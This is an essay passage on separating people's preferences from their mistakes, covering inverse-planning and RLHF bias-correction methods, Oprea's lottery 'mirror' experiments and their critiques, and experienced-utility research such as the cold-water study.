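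### Beliefs, raters and interventions

More recent methods target particular kinds of mistake. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to separate what people want from what they falsely believe. A person watches two short clips of a robot and says which she prefers. Suppose she wants the robot to reach a treasure on the right but believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. She may then prefer a clip in which it moves left, and a program that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes the left side.

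Marklund and Van Roy give each clip a score with two parts:

score = reward during the clip + value she expects after it ends

The program estimates both parts from her choices. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, it recovered the same goal from two people with different beliefs about the edges, but it needed about 15,000 choices from each to be fairly accurate. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected future value then cancels out, so her beliefs about it no longer matter.

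They prove that the reward found in this way matches the person's goals if she ranks uncertain futures by their expected reward. An attitude to risk like the one Buchak defends therefore cannot be one of her goals. If the ticket buyer's choices between guaranteed sums showed that she values money linearly, the natural explanation of her purchase in this framework would be a mistaken belief about her chances.

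Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually assume that all these choices are equally reliable. They express this with a fixed rationality parameter β, which is 1 divided by the temperature T in the choice rule. Horter and colleagues instead ask another language model to estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

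β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(c − D)))

where c is a threshold and s controls how sharply β falls around it. With c = 0.5 and s = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully. One with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and hardly counts.

They tested this on questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to elicit known biases, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger set, which covered 29 biases, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after the adjusted training, and about 2% after ordinary training on the same choices. The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The gain over ordinary training was more than 80 percentage points for biases the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and almost zero for those it detected no better than chance.

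The datasets supplied the list of biases and the measure of which answer was least biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence when logic settles the answer, as when people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But Horter and colleagues also mention the extra weight people give to losses and to immediate rewards as examples of bias. Experiments showing that people choose this way are not enough to show that they are mistaken.

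Researchers can also look for bias by intervening. Biechy and colleagues force failures to reveal a bias that grows with a person's confidence. In their simulations, users with this bias often became stuck on a poor option, and after 1,000 rounds had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users. An observer could tell the two groups apart after 16 to 27 rounds.

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test as it stands. Sixteen forced failures in a row would frustrate real users, and the researchers think developers should never fabricate outcomes. They also warn that an apparent bias may be a correct belief, and that detecting a bias is different from making someone better off.

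### Weighting in the planner or in the reward

All these researchers decided what could count as a mistake before they had any data:

| Method | What the person is assumed to want | What can count as a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The most utility before discounting | False beliefs, discounting and noise |
| Shah and colleagues | Reward in the maze | Whatever makes her collect less of it |
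| Chan and colleagues | The most expected reward | A list of changes to the planning formula |
| Marklund and Van Roy | The most expected reward | False beliefs about what will happen next |
| Horter and colleagues | The answer marked as unbiased | Answers that fit a listed bias |
| Biechy and colleagues | Successes | Misperceived outcomes |

The program needs a list of possible errors chosen in advance, because without one it would have nothing to infer, so choosing the list isn't a fault in itself. The list can also help identify mistakes that people recognise. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers from simulated drivers' actions which objects on the road they attend to, and most drivers would agree that overlooking a cyclist is a mistake.

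Researchers disagree more about whether attitudes to risk are preferences or errors. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) inferred how cautious ten people were in a driving game and called the results "risk preferences". *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) also infers attitudes to risk from behaviour, using cumulative prospect theory, but calls what the theory explains "systematic biases".

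Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, show why it matters whether a program models probability weighting separately. They simulated people judging how a robot should move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. One program assumed that people maximise expected utility, while the other also estimated a probability weighting function and loss aversion. The second program did better than the first when the simulated people chose by prospect theory, but worse when they did not.

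Suppose, ignoring loss aversion, that a collision is as bad for a user as a 100-second delay. The weighting function that Tung and colleagues use, with a parameter of 0.61, gives a 2% chance of a collision a weight of about 10%, so she would accept a detour of up to about 10 seconds to avoid it. A program that assumes expected utility can fit this choice only by treating a collision as equivalent to a 500-second delay. In a dense crowd with a 30% chance of a collision, the program would accept a detour of up to 150 seconds, while she would accept only about 33.

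Choices at several levels of risk would help here, because they would show that the first program fits badly. The second, with its separate weighting function, could recover the 100 seconds. The robot would still have to decide whether to take a 5-second detour to avoid a 2% risk of collision. If the weighting is an error, avoiding the risk is worth an average of 2 seconds to the user, and the robot should go straight ahead. If the weighting is her attitude to risk, avoiding the risk is worth 10 seconds to her, and the robot should take the detour.

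Tung and colleagues describe the weighting as a bias, but they score a program by the value it loses compared with the action the simulated user would choose. If they calculate this value with the user's own formula, as their definition suggests, a program scores better by reproducing the weighting. A good score might then not be evidence that the program had separated what people value from how they treat risk.

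If the weighting were in the reward, the robot would take the detour, because avoiding a small chance of a collision would be something the user wants. Most of the programs described here can't represent this without changes, because they attach rewards to outcomes or actions, not to probabilities. Without those changes, they can include the weighting only in the planner.

Even then, the weighting counts as an error only when the software discards the planner. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the program keeps the inferred reward and plans for it as well as possible, so everything peculiar to the person's own planning is lost. Alice may want this, since she set out for the café. On Buchak's view, a helper should keep the part of the ticket buyer's planner that describes how she takes risks and correct only her false beliefs and slips. A program could follow that rule just as easily, but someone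 would have to specify which parts to keep and which to correct.

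## Whether the pattern remains when the risk is removed

Specifying which parts of a planner to keep requires knowing where the weighting comes from. One way to find out is to remove the risk and leave everything else the same. Suppose someone offers the ticket buyer a certain payment of 5% of $100 instead of a 5% chance of $100. The certain payment is worth exactly $5, whatever her attitude to risk. If she still pays $8 for it, she has made a mistake, and whatever caused it may also explain what she pays for the ticket.

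### Lotteries and their mirrors

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, ran this kind of test. He described each option as a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 boxes with $25 in them and 90 with nothing, and applied two payment rules to the same boxes:

- In a lottery, the participant receives the contents of one box, chosen at random. The example gives a 10% chance of $25.
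- In the lottery's "deterministic mirror", the participant receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100. The example gives $2.50 for certain.

Participants valued a set of boxes by working down a list of sure sums that rose in $1 steps and marking where they began to prefer the sure sum. The main experiment had 184 online participants, who each completed 12 tasks with lotteries and the same 12 with mirrors. Further versions brought the total to 673 participants.

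Prospect theory predicts a fourfold pattern in such values. People overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones. They also pay too much to avoid unlikely losses and too little to avoid likely ones. Oprea found all four parts in the lotteries and again in the mirrors, where the pattern was 97% as strong. The weighting function derived from the mirrors looks much like the one from the lotteries, although the mirrors contain no probabilities.

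Apparent loss aversion also remained when the risk was removed. In one task, half the boxes held a gain of X and half a loss of $10, and participants indicated how large X had to be before they preferred the boxes to nothing. The lottery version is a coin flip between the two amounts. The mirror version pays their average, (X − 10)/2, for certain, so someone who turns it down at X = $16 gives up a certain $3. Participants did turn down such offers, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

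People who deviated more in mirrors also tended to deviate more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. By Oprea's classification, 82% of participants showed the pattern in mirrors. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, as they would if it came purely from their attitude to risk.

Difficulty with multiplication doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suspects that many people settle for a rough impression to avoid the effort of thinking the problem through. The pattern was stronger among participants who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or doubted their own choices. In a version with students and five times the money, the fourfold pattern was weaker under both payment rules. The mirrors also resembled the lotteries less, with a fourfold pattern 82% as strong as the lotteries' and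 loss aversion 54% as strong. Switching from price lists to another standard way of eliciting values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, which makes it harder to interpret the answers as stable preferences.

Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes, and that policymakers should not count them as part of people's welfare. Making a mistake, in his sense, can still be the best way to use limited effort. He claims that the prices people put on lotteries are unlikely to reveal their attitudes to risk reliably, not that people have no such attitudes.

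### Whether participants understood the mirrors

This conclusion depends on participants knowing that a mirror carries no risk. If they mistook it for a lottery, they would value the two equally. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) reanalysed the data with this in mind, and Simonsohn summarises their findings on the blog Data Colada.

Before each set of tasks, participants answered four questions about 100 boxes, 50 containing $16 and 50 empty. They had to say, for instance, how likely they were to receive $16. The answer is 50% for the lottery and 0% for the mirror, which always pays $8. Across both sets of questions, 75% of participants made at least one error.

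Many participants also gave values that make no sense under either rule. Banki and colleagues found that 21% gave dominated answers, such as valuing 10 boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the rate was 12.4%.

Among the 25% of participants who made no errors, the median value for the mirrors was the exact payout, while the median values for the lotteries followed prospect theory. Data Colada also reports that most of these participants showed this pattern individually.

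Banki and colleagues offer two explanations for the other 75%. Some probably thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly. Occasional random prices can look like a taste for long shots, as they did for the woman who usually priced the ticket at $5, and they also make people seem to undervalue likely gains. Suppose that a third of participants pick a random sum between $0 and $25 and the rest always give the exact average payout:

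| Boxes with $25 | Average payout | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | $2.50 | $5.83 |
| 90 of 100 | $22.50 | $19.17 |

Careless answers can also produce the correlation, since someone who answers carelessly in the lotteries will probably do so in the mirrors as well.

### Means, medians and careless answers

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the questions were meant to train participants, not to test them. The software corrected each wrong answer and made the participant try again, so participants had no reason to get it right the first time. The error rate fell by more than half over the course of the mirror questions. Three of the questions could reveal whether a participant mistook the mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants answered all three as if they had. Participants who made more errors also deviated more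 in the lotteries, which mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not explain. Oprea thinks the errors mostly measure low effort.

He also argues that the result for the careful 25% depends on using medians. This group's mean values for the mirrors still differ from the payouts in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the differences are statistically significant in every task he tested. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries is also about as strong in this group as in the full sample.

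Both sides can be right about the numbers. If six people out of ten value the mirror at exactly $2.50 and the other four value it at $10, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $5.50. Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2* defends the median because the question is how people behave, not how much money they would spend in total. For the mirror of the 10% lottery, only about 3% of the participants without errors gave a value near the mean. Oprea argues that the median is unstable, but when Simonsohn redrew the sample 150 times, the median for most mirrors never changed. Still, Simonsohn now thinks the share of people who behave as each theory predicts is more informative than either average.

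The median seems better for describing someone who understands the task, and the mean is useful for showing the direction of the errors. Oprea reports that about 75% of the deviations in mirrors are in the direction of prospect theory. But this is weak evidence for any particular way of thinking, because there is little room to err in the other direction. For example, on a list from $0 to $25, about 90% of random answers to the 10% mirror are above the correct answer of $2.50.

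In the shorter *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea accepts that careless answering can produce the pattern and says that mirrors were designed to measure exactly this sort of behaviour. He adds that subtracting the error in a person's mirrors from her deviation in the lotteries usually leaves little. By this method, if the ticket buyer would pay $11 for 5% of $100 in cash and $13 for the ticket, at most $2 of her price would reflect her attitude to risk. However, the subtraction assumes that she makes the same error in both tasks, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

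Oprea and Banki and colleagues agree that careless answers can look like probability weighting, but they disagree about how common such answers were in the studies that established it. Banki and colleagues argue that Oprea's participants were unusually confused, so we can infer little from them about participants in earlier studies. The argument is strong for experiments such as Tversky and Kahneman's, which reported medians from students who worked through many gambles. It is less reassuring for hybrid models trained on online data, where Thomas and colleagues could explain much of the behaviour by noisier choices and guessing.

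### Newer experiments

Another critique blames the measurement method. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25 in the mirror task. This is far above Banki and colleagues' 21%, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Participants who avoided this error gave mirror values much closer to the true payouts, and most of the pattern came from the random choices of those who made the error.

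A simple choice between two options avoids some of these problems. If people choose at random between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, half of them will take each option, so carelessness alone cannot create a majority for the long shot. The results of such experiments conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries. In an experiment by Wu that Data Colada describes, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Wu's result doesn't fully support prospect theory, because only about half the participants chose the 10% lottery.

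The largest new study is by Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, who ran experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. They examined two patterns, caution over small sums and the common ratio effect. In the common ratio effect, people become more willing to take the riskier option when the chances in both options shrink by the same factor. One pair of problems was:

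| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $23 for certain | 80% chance of $30 |
| Chances divided by five | 20% chance of $23 | 16% chance of $30 |

Expected utility requires the same choice in both rows. The ticket buyer, with g = 0.61 and linear utility, would take the $23 in the first row and the 16% chance in the second, because her weighting function drops steeply just below certainty.

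In the risk-free versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but the amount was written as a formula. The first row became a choice between $23 and 0.8 × $30, which is $24, so taking the $23 was a mistake. Participants also filled in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it paid. From these tables, Bernheim and colleagues could see whether someone had mistaken a risk-free task for a gamble, instead of inferring it from questions asked during training.

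When they counted every answer, both patterns appeared in the risk-free tasks as well as the risky ones, as one would expect from Oprea's argument. When they removed the tasks that people had misunderstood, or made the absence of risk more obvious, the patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the risk-free ones. The researchers attribute the remaining patterns in the risk-free tasks to causes that don't imply any mistake in the risky choices.

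Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain much of the resemblance between risky and risk-free choices in their experiments, and probably a good part of it in Oprea's. But they didn't test the fourfold pattern, so their results bear only indirectly on why someone overpays for a 5% chance. Their check for misunderstanding also missed many clear errors. People who filled in the table correctly still sometimes chose the smaller of two certain sums, so a correct table for a gamble doesn't show that the choice was sound.

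Bernheim and colleagues also question treating people's doubts as a sign of error. When asked why they lacked confidence in a choice, many of their participants said they weren't sure it would turn out well, or that they liked the options about equally. Enke and Graeber's finding that doubt goes with stronger weighting could still be correct, but a person who reports doubt about a gamble may not think she has chosen badly.

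Oprea called his reply to Banki and colleagues an initial one and said a fuller answer would follow once they had published their critique. On the present evidence, his claim that the pattern is almost as strong without risk seems overstated for people who understand what they are choosing. His more modest claim, that effort-saving shortcuts contribute to measured weighting, is much harder to reject.

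### Whether a riskless pattern refutes prospect theory

The economist Peter Wakker, a proponent of debiasing, accepts that people can show irrational patterns without risk, but he argues that similar behaviour in mirrors supports prospect theory instead of refuting it. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational or as confined to risk. In 1979, they wrote that its departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They based their value function partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, which involves no risk.

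Wakker thinks that much of the confusion comes from the word "preference". Economists usually mean whatever a person's choices reveal, mistakes included. By that definition, the weighting in lotteries is still a risk preference even if it also appears in choices without risk. Oprea means a ranking that reflects the person's welfare, and in that sense his conclusion agrees with what Kahneman and Tversky already believed.

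Oprea and Wakker are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In his response to Data Colada, Oprea says that he is supporting one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory, not rejecting the theory. Both would advise against treating the ticket buyer's weighting as something to respect. Wakker's argument doesn't show that they are right, because what Kahneman and Tversky thought of the pattern only settles a question about the history of prospect theory. Buchak could agree with Wakker about that history and still hold that some weighting is reasonable.

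### What either result would show

If later experiments find the same pattern in lotteries and mirrors, even among people who understand both, that would be good evidence that the same difficulty in valuing things with several parts affects both. It would not prove that all the weighting in lotteries is error, because a person can misjudge 5% of $100 and also like long shots. The error and the preference would be hard to tell apart if they moved her price in the same direction.

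Oprea expects that telling people the average payout would shrink the pattern far more in mirrors than in lotteries, and he cites studies in which such information barely changed how people valued lotteries. He explains that someone who knows the average still has to work out how she feels about the risk, and may fall back on the same shortcut. Someone who thinks the weighting is a preference would say that people never cared about the average. Both explanations fit a woman who hears that a lottery ticket returns $5 on average and still buys it for $8.

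A pattern that appears only under risk could still be a mistake, because risk can make a problem harder. Oprea describes an experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) in which people bet on which of two events would happen. The best strategy is to bet everything on the more likely event, but many people split their bets in proportion to the chances. Splitting was about eight percentage points more common when chance determined the payment than when people received the average payout for certain. Few would call this a taste for risk, since betting everything on the more likely event gives a better chance of the same prize. A pattern caused by a mistaken belief in one's own luck would also disappear when the risk was removed, even though it is an error.

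An adviser could still learn something by offering the ticket buyer both versions. If she would pay $13 for 5% of $100 in cash, he can correct that error without taking a position on risk, then ask again about the ticket. If her price for the ticket fell to $5, that would suggest she had no special liking for long shots. If she prices the cash at $5 from the start and the ticket at $13, trouble with percentages probably doesn't explain the difference. He would then need to ask what she expects from the ticket and, after she has bought a few, whether she is glad she did.

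## Whether experienced outcomes can show that a choice was mistaken

Unlike the ticket buyer's price, whether she is glad afterwards is evidence of how the purchase turned out for her. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) proposes a stricter test, which measures how people feel while they live through the results of a choice. By this test, the choice was a mistake if another option would have felt better overall.

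### Utility in choice and in experience

Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which is what a hybrid model estimates. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. A model fitted to his choices would assign both toasters the same utility, although one of them hurts him.

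They distinguish four further quantities:

- Instant utility is how good or bad a person feels at one moment.
- Total utility adds up instant utility over a whole episode.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad the episode seems to her afterwards.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad she expects it to be.

Three axioms say how to compute the total. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. Improving any moment never lowers it. Replacing part of an episode with a better part raises it. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms imply that one can rank episodes by

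total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral feeling the value 0. If people's reports already measure how much better one feeling is than another, v is unnecessary and the total is the area under the curve. An hour of discomfort at level 2 then counts the same as half an hour at level 4. The order of the moments makes no difference, and neither does their date.

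A long walk is less attractive after a morning of tennis, which can make the third axiom look too strong. Kahneman and colleagues answer that tiredness from the tennis already affects how the walk feels, so the total includes it.

### A choice of more pain

The clearest mistake by this standard comes from an experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two male students each went through two trials, half of them in the reverse order:

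- In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C. This still hurt, though less for most of them.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication, 24 of 37 people did so.

The students had also reported their discomfort continuously, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with a finding from their earlier studies, that people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the short trial scores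 8.5 and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5. By this rule, the students would remember the long trial as less painful, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

On average, the students knew the long trial was longer, but they still said it had caused less discomfort overall. None of them mentioned an advantage that would make the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the warming water. They conclude that the choice was a mistake.

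The students seem to have picked the trial they disliked less in memory, without weighing a better ending against the additional pain. This is a reason to doubt the reply that they valued a better ending, even though Ariely and Loewenstein list many areas in which people prefer sequences that improve, including payments and vacations.

Memories can matter, though, either for their own sake or because they affect what people do next. *Back to Bentham?* describes a study of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute at the end of the procedure for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. The added discomfort could be worthwhile if a better memory makes a patient return for an examination she needs. Kahneman and colleagues suppose that few patients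 would agree in advance to more pain for a better memory, but that most who had tried both versions would choose the longer one again. They leave open which preference a doctor should follow.

### Whether losses hurt as much as people expect

People can also misjudge an experience before it happens. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether losses feel as bad as people predict. In their first study, 25 people received $5 and played a guessing game that left them $4 ahead or $4 behind. Another 29 watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt. The forecasters expected the loss to affect them more than the gain, but the players who won were no happier than those who lost.

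The second study compared forecasts and feelings in the same people. Fifty-one students received $5 and then faced a coin toss that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. They expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. The losers were happier than they had predicted, immediately and ten minutes later, while the winners had predicted their feelings accurately. Many losers had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but most instead thought about still being $2 ahead.

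In a separate group, people would risk an average of only $1.86 for an even chance of winning $5. Someone with linear utility who stops at that amount has a fitted loss-aversion parameter (λ) of about 2.7. If she does so because she expects losses to hurt 2.7 times as much as gains please her, and they don't, λ measures a false forecast. A review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) likewise reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion in their choices. A high λ is therefore poor evidence that someone suffers more from losing.

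Setting λ to 1 for every decision would still be rash. The groups were small, and the students gambled with money they had just received, so the losers could easily console themselves. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to see such money as their own, and that the students' forecasts showed loss aversion anyway. They accept that a large loss may hurt more than an equal gain pleases, and claim only that people would still overestimate the hurt. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report such overestimates for larger events, including the end of a relationship and a professor being denied tenure, but these events have no equal gain to compare them with.

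The woman with λ = 2.25 refuses a coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100. If she cares only about how the result feels, and feelings are otherwise proportional to money, refusing is a mistake when losses feel less than 1.5 times as strong as equal gains. The experiments with $3 and $4 don't show what that ratio is for a loss of $100 from her own account.

### What people want besides happiness

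Judging a choice by the experience it leads to assumes that people are trying to have good experiences. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, examined this assumption by asking 2,699 people about choices such as one between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with 6 hours. In most of the surveys, each person said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers agreed 83% of the time.

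The agreement depended heavily on the decision. These are the results for students at Cornell University, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Decision | Chose the happier option | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Selective college or more sociable one | 75% | 3% | 22% |
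| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The disagreements between students' choices and what they expected to make them happier mostly run in one direction, so they are not just careless answers. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped predict it. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any such disagreements, only 7% said they were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

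If people knowingly give up some happiness for a purpose or for their family, lower happiness doesn't show that they chose badly. The survey is limited evidence for this because the choices were hypothetical and people predicted their happiness instead of reporting it. A fifth of the students also said they had tried to make their two answers consistent, so the true agreement may be lower than 83%.

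Two later studies used real decisions. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The students' rankings and their expected wellbeing implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige. Expected life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than expected happy feelings did. This is a problem for the experience test, because the measure that agrees better with choice is less like the momentary feelings that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin want to add up.

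*Experienced versus decision utility* (2023) uses reported wellbeing instead of forecasts. It compares the hours that people in a British household survey worked with the hours that would have maximised their wellbeing, and finds that about three quarters made decisions "not inconsistent" with maximising it. A gap between actual and wellbeing-maximising hours for the remaining quarter doesn't necessarily mean that they chose badly. An earlier version of the paper links such gaps partly to poor health and labour market constraints, and people who work short hours because they can't find longer ones didn't choose those hours.

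### Hope before the draw

For the ticket, one outcome can't show whether the woman paid too much. She might win $100 on a foolish purchase or lose $8 on a sensible one. The test has to compare how buying feels on average with how not buying feels:

average experience of buying = H + 0.05·G − 0.95·L

G is the good feeling after a win, L is the bad feeling after a loss, and H is how she feels between buying the ticket and the draw. Each is measured relative to how she would feel if she hadn't bought the ticket.

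Suppose she cares only about these feelings, and that G and L are proportional to the money, so that a win is worth 92 and a loss is worth −8. The last two terms then come to 4.60 − 7.60, or −3. If H is zero, she made a mistake. But a week of imagining what she would do with $100 is also an experience, and if she enjoys it at least as much as she would enjoy an extra $3, the purchase was worth it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's theory can count this enjoyment, because they require instant utility to include any effect of anticipated events.

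Hope could thus justify some probability weighting, and dread could justify some of the rest. The last column below shows how much the wait would have to be worth to her to justify the whole of her weighting function:

| Chance of $100 | Average payout | Her price | Required value of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $13 | +$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $29 | +$4 |
| 50% | $50 | $42 | −$8 |
| 75% | $75 | $57 | −$18 |
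| 95% | $95 | $79 | −$16 |

For hope to explain her prices, she would have to enjoy waiting for an unlikely prize and suffer while waiting for a likely one. Both are believable, since someone with a 95% chance may mostly worry about missing out, but a wait as unpleasant as losing $16 seems a lot for a $100 prize. An adviser could test this by shortening the wait. If her price stayed at $13 when the draw followed within seconds, hope would explain little of it. Probability weighting also appears in experiments with imaginary payoffs, where there is no draw to look forward to. Hope is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless people answer such questions as if the draw were real.

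If the adviser only asks her afterwards whether she is glad she bought the ticket, her answer could leave out the hope she felt while waiting. In the cold-water paper, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people may leave out hope when they look back on an episode that ended in disappointment. Here, 19 tickets in 20 end that way. The adviser would do better to ask how she feels during the wait as well.

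With perfect records of the woman's feelings, the test could show that she misjudged how winning, losing or waiting would feel, but not that her attitude to risk is an error, unless we first assume that she should be neutral towards risks to her own experience. The three axioms don't justify that assumption, because they cover how to add up experience over time, not how to combine chances. Averaging over wins and losses assumes risk neutrality, and Thoma and Buchak deny that rationality requires it.

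### Whether feelings can be added and compared

In the cold-water choice, the long trial was the short trial plus more pain, so it was worse whatever units one uses for pain. Judging the ticket is harder because it requires knowing how many small disappointments an occasional thrill makes up for.

Critics doubt that people's ratings can provide this. A person who rates her happiness at 8 might feel no better than another who rates hers at 6. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues reply that feelings are like temperature, where "neither hot nor cold" gives everyone a natural zero. They add that an observer's minute-by-minute estimates of colonoscopy patients' discomfort predicted the patients' own later ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that people use broadly similar scales. But the ticket calculation and the claim that losses feel no stronger than gains both require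 equal steps on either side of zero, which a shared zero doesn't guarantee. Kermer and colleagues' finding that people overestimate the pain of losing is less vulnerable to this problem, because it compares two ratings of the same loss.

*Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that episodes can be added up only if the measurement captures every relevant feeling and each episode's value is independent of the episodes combined with it, and that few episodes may meet both conditions. Ticket buying might fail the second if the tenth losing ticket in a row feels worse than the first. Comerford and Lades (2022) argue that feeling responsible for a decision can lead people to choose an option other than the one they would prefer to be given. A woman who would blame herself for wasting $8 might decline the ticket but be pleased if someone else decided to buy it for her. Her choice would then be weak evidence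 of how she would feel when software chooses on her behalf.

### Choosing experience as the standard

People also get used to what happens to them. Most are surprised to learn that lottery winners are not particularly happy and that people with paraplegia are not always miserable. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think this surprise comes from imagining the moment of change instead of the life that follows. If so, someone who buys a lottery ticket expecting a jackpot to make her happy for years overpays because she has predicted wrongly.

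Adaptation also counts against treating experience as a complete standard for judging choices. Someone who has adapted to losing the use of her legs may feel as cheerful as before and still be willing to give up a great deal to walk again. A defender of the standard can say that she misjudges how much happier walking would make her. She can answer that she wants to walk whether or not it makes her happier, and no measurement of her feelings would show that she is wrong to want it.

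Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept this limit. They apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant standard, and say this covers some human outcomes but not all. They also don't conclude that anyone should override people's choices. They reject the argument that people should be left alone because people know what is good for them, and think the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons for not interfering. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, Kahneman later gave up on happiness.

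The value judgment is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Adding reports of feelings to the data on choices doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because somebody still has to decide that the person wants good feelings. For a painful medical procedure, nearly everyone would agree that less pain is better, other things being equal. The adviser can ask the woman why she buys the ticket. If she says she enjoys the wait, her feelings over the next few draws are a fair test of the purchase by her own standard. If she buys it because the proceeds go to her daughter's school, a miserable week before the draw would not show that she was wrong.

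## Whether people have a settled preference that reflection would reveal

An adviser who asks the woman why she buys the ticket assumes that she has an answer. Debiasing similarly assumes that she has a consistent preference behind her inconsistent choices, and that the right correction would recover it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists have no good reason to believe this. If she has no such preference, nobody can say whether her weighting departs from it.

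### The rational agent inside the person

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They think this amounts to modeling a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but faults in the shell, such as poor attention or weak self-control, keep the person from acting on them.

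Purification faces the problem that Thoma raised. When two choices conflict, either could be the mistake. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Being told that the mug is yours seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

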